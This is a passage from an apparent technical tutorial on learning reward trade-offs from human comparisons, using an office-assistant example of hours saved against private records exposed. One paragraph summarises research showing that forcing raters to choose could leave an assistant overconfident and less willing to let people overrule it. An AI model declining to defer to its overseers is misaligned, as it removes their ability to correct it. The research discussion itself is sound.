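The potentials cancel over the whole task, so the assistant makes the same decisions. But an auditor who read the shaped rewards step by step would see that a record subtracts 1 point and 8 hours add 2, and would infer a rate of 4 hours per record. The rate for complete outcomes is still 6 hours per record, so auditors should score complete outcomes rather than single steps.

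Ng and colleagues introduced this kind of shaping in 1999 to add rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, only this shaping and multiplying the rewards by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour.

Demonstrations also can't reveal how reward is divided among the possible results of one action. Suppose moving a file exposes a record half the time. A reward of −3 for an exposure and 0 otherwise averages −1.5, but so does a reward of −2 for an exposure and −1 otherwise. An expert's behaviour depends only on the average, so it is the same under both rewards. If a new file system cuts the chance of exposure to 10%, the averages become −0.3 and −1.1.

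Skalse and colleagues list what stays free under each kind of data:

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| An expert's behaviour, if the expert takes only the best actions and sometimes takes each of them | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| An expert's behaviour, if costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | Shaping; shifts between possible results with the same average |
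| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Positive scaling; rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that keeps step rewards in order and zero at zero |
| Comparisons of any stretches, with Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with Bradley-Terry noise | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting points; rewards for steps that no run reaches |
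| Choices between gambles over whole runs | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole runs, plus positive scaling |

Noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than error-free ones because they also reveal scale, but Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

They conclude that, in a fixed environment, most of these sources determine enough of the reward to compute the best behaviour, with error-free comparisons as the notable exception. They also prove that, for any data source that permits shifts of reward between possible results, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The proof assumes that the reward can depend freely on where a step leads. In the file example, it does not apply to a reward restricted to hours and records, because "no exposure" has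 to score zero. The choice of features can therefore settle a rate that the data leave open, but the auditor then relies on that choice being right.

They also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other allows. Most sources are ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays the same, so collecting data in several environments seems more promising than combining different kinds of feedback in a single environment.

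### Where summed rewards fall short

When developers train a reward model on comparisons of behaviour, they usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one stretch of behaviour to another depends only on the total reward of each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this preference model is not identifiable in three cases. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons between all stretches of a given length always lead to a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

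**Comparisons without noise.** In their counterexample, a safe action scores 0, while a risky one has equal chances of a win and a loss that scores −10. The risk is worth taking if the win scores 11 but not if it scores 9. In both cases, a rater who compares results without error ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. Similarly, a shortcut might save 8 hours half the time and expose one record the other half. It is worth taking only if k is below 8, but for every positive k the rater prefers saving 8 hours to no change, and no change to exposing a record.

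The same problem can arise even when no outcome is random. Suppose that failing immediately loses 10 points and a two-step detour avoids failure. The detour is better than failing if each step loses 4 points, for a total of 8, but worse if each step loses 6, for a total of 12. A single step loses less than failing at either rate, so comparing single steps with failing gives the same result for both.

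**Tasks of varying length.** If raters compare stretches of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no comparison, but it can change which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1, the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever. In the office, suppose a careful route takes 10 steps and exposes nothing, while a shortcut takes 4 steps, saves the same hours and exposes one record. With b = 3, the careful route scores 3 points higher, but subtracting 1 point from every step makes it score 3 points lower. The constant acts as a penalty on each step, and the comparisons don't determine its size. A model that gives each finished answer a single score avoids this problem.

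Comparisons of single steps give no information about the discount factor, because it has no effect on the reward of a single step. Suppose exposing a record subtracts 3 points now and saves 10 hours one step later, worth 5 points before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hours are worth 4.5 points and exposing the record raises the total reward. With 0.5, they are worth 2.5 points and it lowers the total. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of reward learning, which fine-tune language models, compare single steps in this sense. The undetermined discount factor matters if a developer later uses the reward to plan over several steps.

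They propose a different model, in which people judge a stretch by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. They prove that this model is identifiable, with or without noise, and find that it better predicts the preferences of people recruited online to judge deliveries in a grid world. It assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible where they lack expertise, and that they judge the decision rather than the luck that followed. The proof also covers only which behaviour is best in the environment under study. If the assistant's only choices there were 2-hour and 12-hour offers, every k between 2 and 12 would lead to the same best behaviour, so a reward model could meet this standard with the wrong rate.

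All these results assume that people choose the way the model describes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model of behaviour will ever be exactly right, and cite work on how people discount the future and respond to risk. A wrong model can exclude the true rate, which is worse than leaving the range wide. If the rater accepted the 10-hour offer only because they overlooked the exposed record, k might be 15, outside the range of 3 to 10.

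### The feasible reward set

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many of its algorithms pick one reward out of all those that fit, by criteria such as maximum entropy. More recent theoretical work tries to estimate the whole collection, which researchers call the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as all rewards, within fixed bounds, under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The admissible range is a small example. An expert who refuses 3 hours and accepts 10 behaves optimally for every k from 3 to 10. (The ends count because either choice is optimal in a tie.)

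Every feasible reward is the sum of a term like potential-based shaping and a penalty on each action the expert never takes. Each penalty can be any size within the bounds. So watching an expert turn down every exposure shows that exposures are bad enough to refuse, but not how bad they are.

Estimating the set takes a lot of data. For tasks with S situations, A actions and H steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

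(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

to get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ. When S is large, ten times as many situations require about a hundred times as much data. They also show that sampling every situation equally often comes close to this bound, so there is little room for a cleverer method.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that a simpler form of reward isn't enough, even if both the rewards and the environment's dynamics are weighted sums of known features. The proof carries over to the office. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of task, each with the same offer of 6 hours for one record. If the expert accepts in all of them, k can be anything up to 6. If the expert accepts in 999 and refuses in one, both choices must be optimal, so k is exactly 6. An auditor who has missed even one kind of task can't tell whether k is exactly 6 or could be anything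 up to 6.

Lazzati and colleagues also object that the set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can output them all. This is a serious problem for a neural network, but less of a problem for a single rate, because two numbers describe its range.

They instead grade each reward separately, by measuring how much worse the expert's behaviour is than the best available under that reward. A smaller shortfall means better compatibility. Suppose an expert refuses 6 hours for one record. Rates of 5.9 and 1 are both infeasible, because the expert should have accepted under either. But with a = 0.5, the expert gives up 0.05 points under the first and 2.5 under the second. The amount of data that Lazzati and colleagues need to learn the environment's dynamics grows with the number of features instead of the number of situations. An auditor could use this approach to check whether a trained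 model's rate is compatible with the demonstrations, but it would not show how many other rates are also compatible.

Real experts also make mistakes, which can leave the feasible set empty. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle this by stating in advance how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best. This loosens each person's inequality, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Suppose one expert gives up a record for 5 hours and another refuses to give one up for 6. If neither made a mistake, k would have to be at most 5 and at least 6. If the first expert's choice may be worse than the best by up to 2 hours' worth, and the second's by up to 1, k can be anywhere from 5 to 7.

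Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never widens the set, and that the set shrinks if a new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to the error allowed, in situations the others never reached. With enough coverage, they can recover rewards under which the true best behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to it. All of this depends on the stated error limits being large enough. If the second expert's choice was actually worse by the equivalent of 2 hours, the true rate would be 4, which is outside the range of 5 to 7.

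Even a correct set contains useless rewards. A constant reward makes all behaviour equally good, so it satisfies all of these inequalities. In the office example this is a = b = 0, which has no trade-off rate. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Fixing a at 1 prevents this here, but the solver still has to return some b between 3 and 10. It returns 3 if its objective is to minimise b and 10 if its objective is to maximise b.

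## Choose questions that narrow the range

When existing choices leave the admissible range wide, an auditor can ask raters more questions, but many questions would not narrow it. A rater who prefers saving 6 hours with no exposure to saving 5 hours with one exposure reveals nothing about the trade-off rate, because every positive k implies that preference. The same is true of any pair in which one option is better on every attribute. Among offers that involve a trade-off, only those between 3 and 10 hours can narrow the range in the example, because the rater's two answers already determine how they would respond to the rest.

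### Halving the range

Suppose the rater's rate is 7 hours per record and they answer without error. The auditor offers the middle of the remaining range each time:

| Hours offered for one record | Answer | Remaining range for k | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Refuse | 6.5 to 10 | 3.5 |
| 8.25 | Accept | 6.5 to 8.25 | 1.75 |
| 7.375 | Accept | 6.5 to 7.375 | 0.875 |

Three answers narrow the range to under one hour, and nine would narrow it to under one minute. Fewer questions are needed because each offer depends on the previous answer. An auditor who had to fix the offers in advance would need seven evenly spaced ones to narrow the range as much as these three do. Sometimes even fewer are enough. The first answer already shows that the assistant should refuse 6 hours for one record, so the other two questions are unnecessary if only 6-hour offers are in doubt.

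Real raters make mistakes, especially when a question tests a rate close to their own. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a = 0.5, this rater would answer the three questions correctly 56%, 65% and 55% of the time. The chance of three correct answers is 20%, and any wrong answer leaves a range that excludes 7.

Questions near the rate are still the most useful ones, as long as the auditor treats the answers as evidence instead of proof. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure a question's value by its Fisher information, which determines how precisely a large sample can pin down the weights. For a single feature, one comparison contributes

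(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first option. The second factor is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when the answer is predictable. If the auditor knows that a = 0.5, one answer about a 7-hour offer carries as much information about k as roughly 167 answers about a 20-hour offer.

With several features, the information becomes a matrix, and Shen and colleagues recommend choosing questions that maximise its determinant. This reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights, so it isn't ideal for an auditor who wants only one rate. For example, if k = 7 and a = 0.5, the best two offers by this rule are about 4 and 10 hours, because a can't be estimated from answers at 7 hours alone. Offers closer to 7 would be better for estimating only k.

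### Questions that are informative and easy

Nobody knows in advance where the rate lies, so active preference learning chooses each question using the answers so far. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) develops a version for robots in which the learner keeps a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer, the learner multiplies each probability by how likely that answer would be under those weights. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the learner picks the best next question each time.

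It is hard to define the "best" question. A popular rule, volume removal, favours questions whose possible answers are equally likely under the learner's current estimates. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is optimal under this rule, although the answer would reveal nothing. Even when the options differ, a person may be unable to tell them apart, as with reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

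They propose maximising information gain instead:

information gain = learner's uncertainty about the answer − rater's expected uncertainty when answering

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits, and an even chance between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the auditor thinks k is equally likely to be 4 or 8, with a = 0.5:

| Question | Chance of accepting if k = 4 | Chance of accepting if k = 8 | Information gain |
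|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two identical plans | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Save 6 hours for one record | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| Save 30 hours for five records | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal ranks all three questions equally, since the average chance of each answer is 50%. Information gain favours the last question, which presents the same trade as the second at five times the size, because the rater would find it easy to answer at either rate. Enlarging the trade works only if the reward is a weighted sum over that whole span, so an auditor who suspects that later hours are worth less should keep the offers small.

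In simulations of four robot tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain learned people's weights faster than volume removal. Participants in a small user study also found information gain's questions easier and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two tasks where the researchers compared it. The method also includes a rule for stopping when no remaining question is expected to yield enough information to justify the effort of asking it. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes both methods and several others. One of them targets disagreements that would change the best behaviour, which suits an auditor who cares more about a decision than about the exact weights.

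### When the rater makes mistakes

An auditor can keep the halving method without discarding the half that the rater seems to rule out. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) describes the procedure. The auditor starts with a probability distribution over the range and asks about its median. If answers are correct 80% of the time, the auditor multiplies the probabilities on the indicated side by 0.8 and those on the other side by 0.2, then rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, if every rate from 3 to 10 starts out equally likely, a refusal at 6.5 hours leaves a 20% chance that k is below 6.5. The next offer is about 7.8 hours, instead of the 8.25 that would result from discarding the lower half. If the refusal was a mistake, later answers can raise the 20% again.

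The paper acknowledges that the assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful, because questions get harder near the target. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) gives the corresponding update when the chance of a correct answer varies with the question. With a Bradley-Terry rater, the auditor can multiply the weight on each candidate k by the probability of the observed answer under that k.

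Active methods for choosing questions cope better with random error than with changing preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with 3 to 15 relevant features answering up to 50 questions, and compared active methods with random questions. When people were only error-prone about close calls, a Bayesian active method stayed ahead of random questions even at high noise. When people's weights varied from one question to the next, the advantage mostly disappeared. When a person with ten features changed their preferences partway through, the active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer applied.

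The same could happen in the office. After the three answers above, every new offer would fall between 6.5 and 7.375 hours, so an auditor who trusted those answers completely wouldn't notice if the rater's rate had since dropped to 5. Repeating an early question later is a quick way to check for this. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which participants departed from their usual answer to some repeated dilemmas 10–18% of the time.

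Evidence from language models is mixed. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two data sets and three models, and two rules from classical experimental design performed best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent improvements over existing methods. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection at equal labelling budgets and finds random selection hard to beat. These tests measure a model's overall quality, which depends on thousands of features. An auditor who wants to know one rate, and already knows which offers are relevant to it, has a much easier problem.

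### Other ways to ask

A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of an offer the rate is on. Other types of question can reveal more, but each relies on an additional assumption. Here is what they would reveal about a rater whose rate is 7:

| Type | Question | Answer and what it implies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | Would you expose one record to save 6.5 hours? | No, so k is above 6.5 | The rater can tell which option they prefer |
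| Direct matching | How many hours would make up for one exposed record? | 7, so k = 7 | The rater can produce an accurate number |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to prevent one exposure, and to save one hour? | $350 and $50, so k = 7 | A dollar is worth the same in both answers |
| Lottery | Would you accept an even chance of either saving 8 hours or exposing one record? | Yes, so k is below 8 | The rater weighs outcomes by their probabilities |
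| Rating | Score these from 0 to 100: no change, 10 hours saved, one record exposed. | 50, 70 and 36, so k = 14/2 = 7 | Equal steps on the scale have equal worth |

Asking the rater about the lottery shows whether to take the gamble, which error-free comparisons of the separate results in the previous section could not show. An auditor can also narrow the range by changing the odds. If the chance of saving 8 hours is q, the rater should be indifferent when k = 8q/(1 − q).

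Matching gives the rate in one answer, but if the rater's number may be off by an hour either way, the remaining range is 2 hours wide, slightly wider than after two error-free halvings. The form of the question can also shift the answer. People tend to give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match, which psychologists call the prominence effect. A rater who considers privacy more important might say that 7 hours make up for one record and still refuse an offer of 8.

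Payment questions have a similar problem, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to obtain it. If the rater would pay $350 to prevent an exposure but demand $700 to permit one, the implied rate is 7 or 14 hours per record, depending on the wording. A bias that inflates all payments by the same factor cancels in the ratio, but one that affects privacy more than time distorts the rate. A sensible precaution is to ask for a match first, then test it with ordinary offers on either side.

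### Trade-offs across prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer to a prompt is than another. The usual feedback is ordinal and records only which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal feedback can always select the model the developer would most prefer.

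The office example illustrates the proof. Assistants A and B differ on only two tasks. On the first, A keeps a record private and B exposes it. On the second, B saves 6 more hours than A. Every developer who values both privacy and time prefers A's result on the first task and B's on the second, so they all produce the same labels. But a developer with k = 4 prefers B overall, and one with k = 8 prefers A. An algorithm given only the labels must choose the same assistant for both developers, so its choice is wrong for one of them.

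The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and it allows the developer to weigh prompts in any way. If a rater compared the two assistants' combined results, the choice would show whether the rate is above or below 6. Comparisons within a prompt can also narrow the range if the prompt includes both hours and records and the same k applies elsewhere. Shen and colleagues also let raters compare answers to different prompts, and found that this made labelling significantly more efficient. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to how developers usually collect comparisons, but a much weaker one to comparisons in general.

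Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers to state the most they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected over 25,000 of these judgments. The labelers said anecdotally that choosing an answer and stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. The researchers then trained language models so that differences in implied reward matched the stated payments. They compared this method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on ordinary comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

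Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could say which model was better overall. Each method used the labeler's feedback on the individual prompts to decide how to mix the two models. In 401 trials, the payment-based method favoured the labeler's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts contained information about trade-offs, although the researchers had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

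In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels, and the payment-based method achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO. Since the method trained on exact reward differences and the researchers scored its output by reward, this shows that accurate sizes help, without showing that people can provide them. The third experiment used the human payments in ordinary chatbot training:

| Measure | DPO | Payment-based method |
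|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The method did better where labelers thought more was at stake and worse on style, as we would expect if it had learned to prioritise. But the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, and the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical payments are not very different from real ones. To recover the trade-off rate between privacy and time, an auditor would also need any difference between hypothetical and real payments to be about the same for both.

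### The case for comparisons

People are often better at comparing than at producing numbers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to compare pairs. To make the results comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons:

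| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

In the other three tasks, people also had a lower error rate and took less time when comparing than when giving numbers. (Taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement between people.) If people compared two items by first working out a number for each, converting their numerical answers into comparisons should have been about as accurate as asking them to compare. It was less accurate, so they apparently judge pairs in some other way.

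Each comparison still carries less information than an accurate number. Shah and colleagues show that, as the number of answers grows, the error of both methods shrinks at the same rate, so comparisons are more accurate if their noise is low enough. They recommend measuring the noise of each method on a few questions with known answers. Questions about the value of a private record have no known answers, but an auditor could repeat some of them and see which format gives more consistent answers. The payment task of Whitfill and Slocum avoids part of the problem, because labelers first compare the two answers and then add an amount.

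### Weights for a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. An algorithm finds the largest possible set of transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's comparisons to break these ties.

The researchers began by asking 100 online participants which patient attributes a policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Participants most often favoured considering age (80 mentions, against 10 for ignoring it), health behaviour such as drinking (53 against 5) and general health (44 against 9). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept these three attributes and gave each two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before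 diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

This gives eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 participants judged every pair, making 8,092 comparisons. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one profile is at least as good on every attribute, if people prefer younger, healthier patients who drink less. Participants had to weigh one attribute against another only in the other nine. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model in its older form, where the chance of choosing profile i over j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). The logarithm of p corresponds to the reward used so far.

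| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score p | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

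The algorithm finds the maximum number of transplants, then chooses the set with the highest total score among those that reach that number. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Pairs with hard-to-match blood types accounted for most of the change.

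Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with the alternative weights, which keep the order but make the gaps tiny and equal. The results barely changed. If two tied sets differ by a single patient, the higher-ranked patient wins whatever the size of the gap. Gap sizes can matter when the sets differ by more than one patient. For example, one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile together outscore two patients with the second profile under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but lose under the alternative weights (1.993 to 1.998). Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations.

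The numbers would matter a great deal if the algorithm could trade one patient for two. Under the original scores, saving one patient with the top profile outweighs saving two with the second, while under the alternative weights the two patients win easily. Freedman and colleagues rule out this use because they never asked participants to compare different numbers of patients. They also point out that a score four times as high does not make saving someone four times as important, since it only reflects how often people chose that profile. (In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman replaces the single set of scores with a distribution, because participants disagreed.)

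If an office assistant used its reward model only to break ties between plans that save equal hours, it would choose the plan with fewer exposures at any positive k, whether 3 or 10. But if it has to decide whether 6 extra hours justify one more exposure, someone needs to have asked the raters about offers near 6 hours.

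## Record comparisons that people cannot decide

Questions near 6 hours help only if the rater can answer them. Most labelling interfaces use a forced choice, in which the rater must pick A or B and cannot answer "equal" or "cannot say". A rater without a preference still has to pick one, and the interface records that choice like any other.

### Four causes of an even split

Suppose half of the forced choices accept 6 hours for one record. The raters might be exactly indifferent, have a preferential gap, answer carelessly or disagree with one another. If they otherwise make no mistakes, a few more questions would tell these causes apart:

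| Cause | Same rater, 6 hours again | Offer raised to 6.5 hours | Offer raised to 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie (k = 6) | Answer may change | Accepts | Accepts |
| Preferential gap from 5 to 8 hours | Answer may change | Answer may still change | Accepts |
| Carelessness | Answer may change | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| Disagreement (half have k = 4, half k = 8) | Each rater repeats their answer | Each rater repeats their answer | Everyone accepts |

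Typical reward-modelling data include no such follow-up questions, and the Bradley-Terry model treats every even split as a sign of equal scores. Even splits therefore pull the fit toward k = 6, whatever their cause.

A gap also distorts the fit when there is plenty of data. Suppose a rater with a gap from 5 to 8 hours answers a hundred questions about each of five offers. They refuse every 3-hour offer, accept every 10-hour offer, and choose as if at random at 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 hours, accepting half the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit has k = 6.5 and a of about 0.81, which describes someone who has a definite rate and makes mistakes. It predicts that the rater accepts 7.5-hour offers 69% of the time instead of half the time, and 3-hour offers about 6% of the time instead of never.

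Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version of this. A person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and a learner that assumes complete preferences will model this inconsistency as limited rationality. They study a game in which an assistant decides whether to act on its own or defer to a person. Earlier work on this game found that the assistant has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and models them as irrational. Forcing people to choose between incomparable options could therefore make an assistant less likely to let them overrule it.

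### Coding "cannot decide" as a tie

Adding a third button does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how the fit should use those answers. The easiest option is to count "cannot decide" as half a choice for each side. Suppose the rater refuses 3 hours, accepts 10 and cannot decide at 6. The split answer fits best when the two sides score equally at 6 hours, which requires k = 6. Raising both weights together keeps the 6-hour score at zero and improves the fit to the other two answers, so a keeps rising until the developer stops training or a penalty on large weights limits it. At a = 4, the model predicts that the rater accepts 6.5 hours 88% of the time, but the rater can't decide about that offer either. The two clear answers only place k between 3 and 10, so the exact rate comes from an answer that expressed no preference.

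Statisticians have better models of ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two of them to language-model training. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, a rater reports a preference only when one option seems better by more than some threshold α. If d is the score of the offer minus the score of doing nothing, then

P(accept) = σ(d − α) and P(refuse) = σ(−d − α)

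and the remaining probability goes to ties. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of a preference. It keeps the ratio of acceptances to refusals the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, which the Rao-Kupper model does not.

With a = 2, k = 6 and α = 2, the Rao-Kupper model fits the rater's answers quite well. It predicts a 98% chance of refusing 3 hours, a chance above 99% of accepting 10, and a 76% chance of a tie at 6. At 6.5 hours, the chance of a tie is still 68%. If the rater instead compares saving 6.5 hours with saving 6, with one record exposed either way, the score difference is the same as between the 6.5-hour offer and doing nothing. The model therefore predicts a 68% chance of a tie again, although one option is half an hour better. Davidson's model has the same problem, because its probabilities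 also depend only on the score difference. Both models describe someone who can't perceive small differences, whereas a rater with a gap perceives them but can't weigh an advantage in hours against a disadvantage in privacy.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that a Bradley-Terry model with ties captures preferences more accurately than one without. It also states that the study had no preference data in which people had marked ties, because such data are expensive and slow to collect. The results therefore provide little evidence about what raters mean when they choose a middle option.

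### The small-improvement question as a labelling procedure

Thornley's distinction between indifference and a gap suggests a way to find out. Any slight improvement settles an indifferent person's choice, so the labeller can make one and see what happens:

1. Offer 6 hours for one record, with four possible answers: accept, refuse, exactly as good as doing nothing, and don't know.
2. If the rater answers "exactly as good" or "don't know", ask whether they prefer saving 6.5 hours to saving 6 when both expose one record. This checks that half an hour matters to them.
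3. Offer 6.5 hours for one record against doing nothing, and then 5.5 hours.
4. If the rater accepts 6.5 and refuses 5.5, record a tie at 6. If they remain undecided about either offer, record a gap and keep changing the hours in both directions until they give clear answers.

The check in step 2 matters because even an indifferent rater might not notice an improvement of one second, and then it would not settle the comparison. The size of the improvement also limits what the procedure can detect. For example, half-hour steps will miss a gap only ten minutes wide. Offering 30 hours for one record and repeating a few questions later would help catch careless raters.

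The four answers come from *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), which asked people to compare pairs of gambles. Besides ranking one gamble above the other, people could say that they ranked the two exactly the same or that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the study used an algorithm that estimated each person's preferences from their answers and used the estimate to choose which gamble to pay them in a question they had never seen. The algorithm counted "exactly the same" as information and ignored every "don't know", so guessing could only make the estimate less accurate. People seem to have used the answers as intended. Nearly everyone answered "exactly the same" when a gamble appeared against itself. "Don't know" answers took the longest and tended to involve gambles that were far apart.

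A developer could treat the office answers in the same way. A tie at 6 hours adds the equation 6a − b = 0. A gap from 5 to 8 hours adds only the two inequalities at its edges, 5a − b ≤ 0 and 8a − b ≥ 0. An ordinary fit will still return a single k between 5 and 8, so the "cannot decide" labels are worth keeping even if the fit ignores them, because without them nobody could later tell which of the model's predictions lack support from the rater.

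### Preferences as a set of utility functions

Economists represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. In the version that Aumann proposed in 1962, which Nielsen and Rigotti summarise, a person finds A at least as good as B if and only if

u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set U

where u stands for expected utility if the options are gambles. If some members of the set favour A and others favour B, the person can't compare them. If the set has only one member, this is ordinary utility theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms, given a technical condition on the prizes. They also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

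In the office, the set could contain the function hours − k × records for every k from 3 to 10. This measures everything in hours, and doing nothing scores zero:

| Choice | Score difference at k = 3 | Score difference at k = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours for one record, or nothing | −1 | −8 | Refuse |
| 6 hours for one record, or nothing | +3 | −4 | Undecided |
| 6.5 hours for one record, or nothing | +3.5 | −3.5 | Undecided |
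| 12 hours for one record, or nothing | +9 | +2 | Accept |
| 25 hours for two records, or nothing | +19 | +5 | Accept |
| 25 hours for four records, or nothing | +13 | −15 | Undecided |
| 6.5 hours instead of 6, one record either way | +0.5 | +0.5 | Accept |

Checking the two ends of the range is enough. The score at any rate in between is a weighted average of the scores at 3 and 10, so if one option scores higher than another at both ends, it also scores higher at every rate between them. A set containing only the two end functions would therefore represent the same preferences, so the set can be unique only in a qualified sense.

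The table therefore reproduces the rater's preferential gap, which no single score could.

An offer of exactly 10 hours for one record is better than nothing at every rate below 10 and exactly as good as nothing at k = 10. Aumann's rule counts this as a strict preference for the offer, because the offer is at least as good as nothing under every member of the set and better under some. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, studies sets in which a strict preference requires every member to rank the option strictly higher. Under that rule, the offer would be undecided. An auditor can avoid the issue by treating the ends of the range as approximate.

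Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend several ways to build incomplete preferences into AI systems, including rewards with several components and utilities that are intervals instead of numbers. With intervals, the 6.5-hour offer would have a utility from −3.5 to +3.5, and the 6-hour offer one from −4 to +3. These intervals overlap, so a system that compared only intervals could not rank the two offers, although every member of the set ranks the 6.5-hour offer higher. A system that keeps hours and records as separate components avoids this problem because it can compare both offers at the same rate.

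They also suggest modelling human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other where they can, and finally decides. In the office, the person evaluates the offers by hours and exposures, then settles the 2-hour and 12-hour offers by weighing the two. Weighing does not settle the 6-hour offer, so whatever the person does about it comes from the decision step and is not evidence of a trade-off rate.

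### A range that more questions cannot shrink

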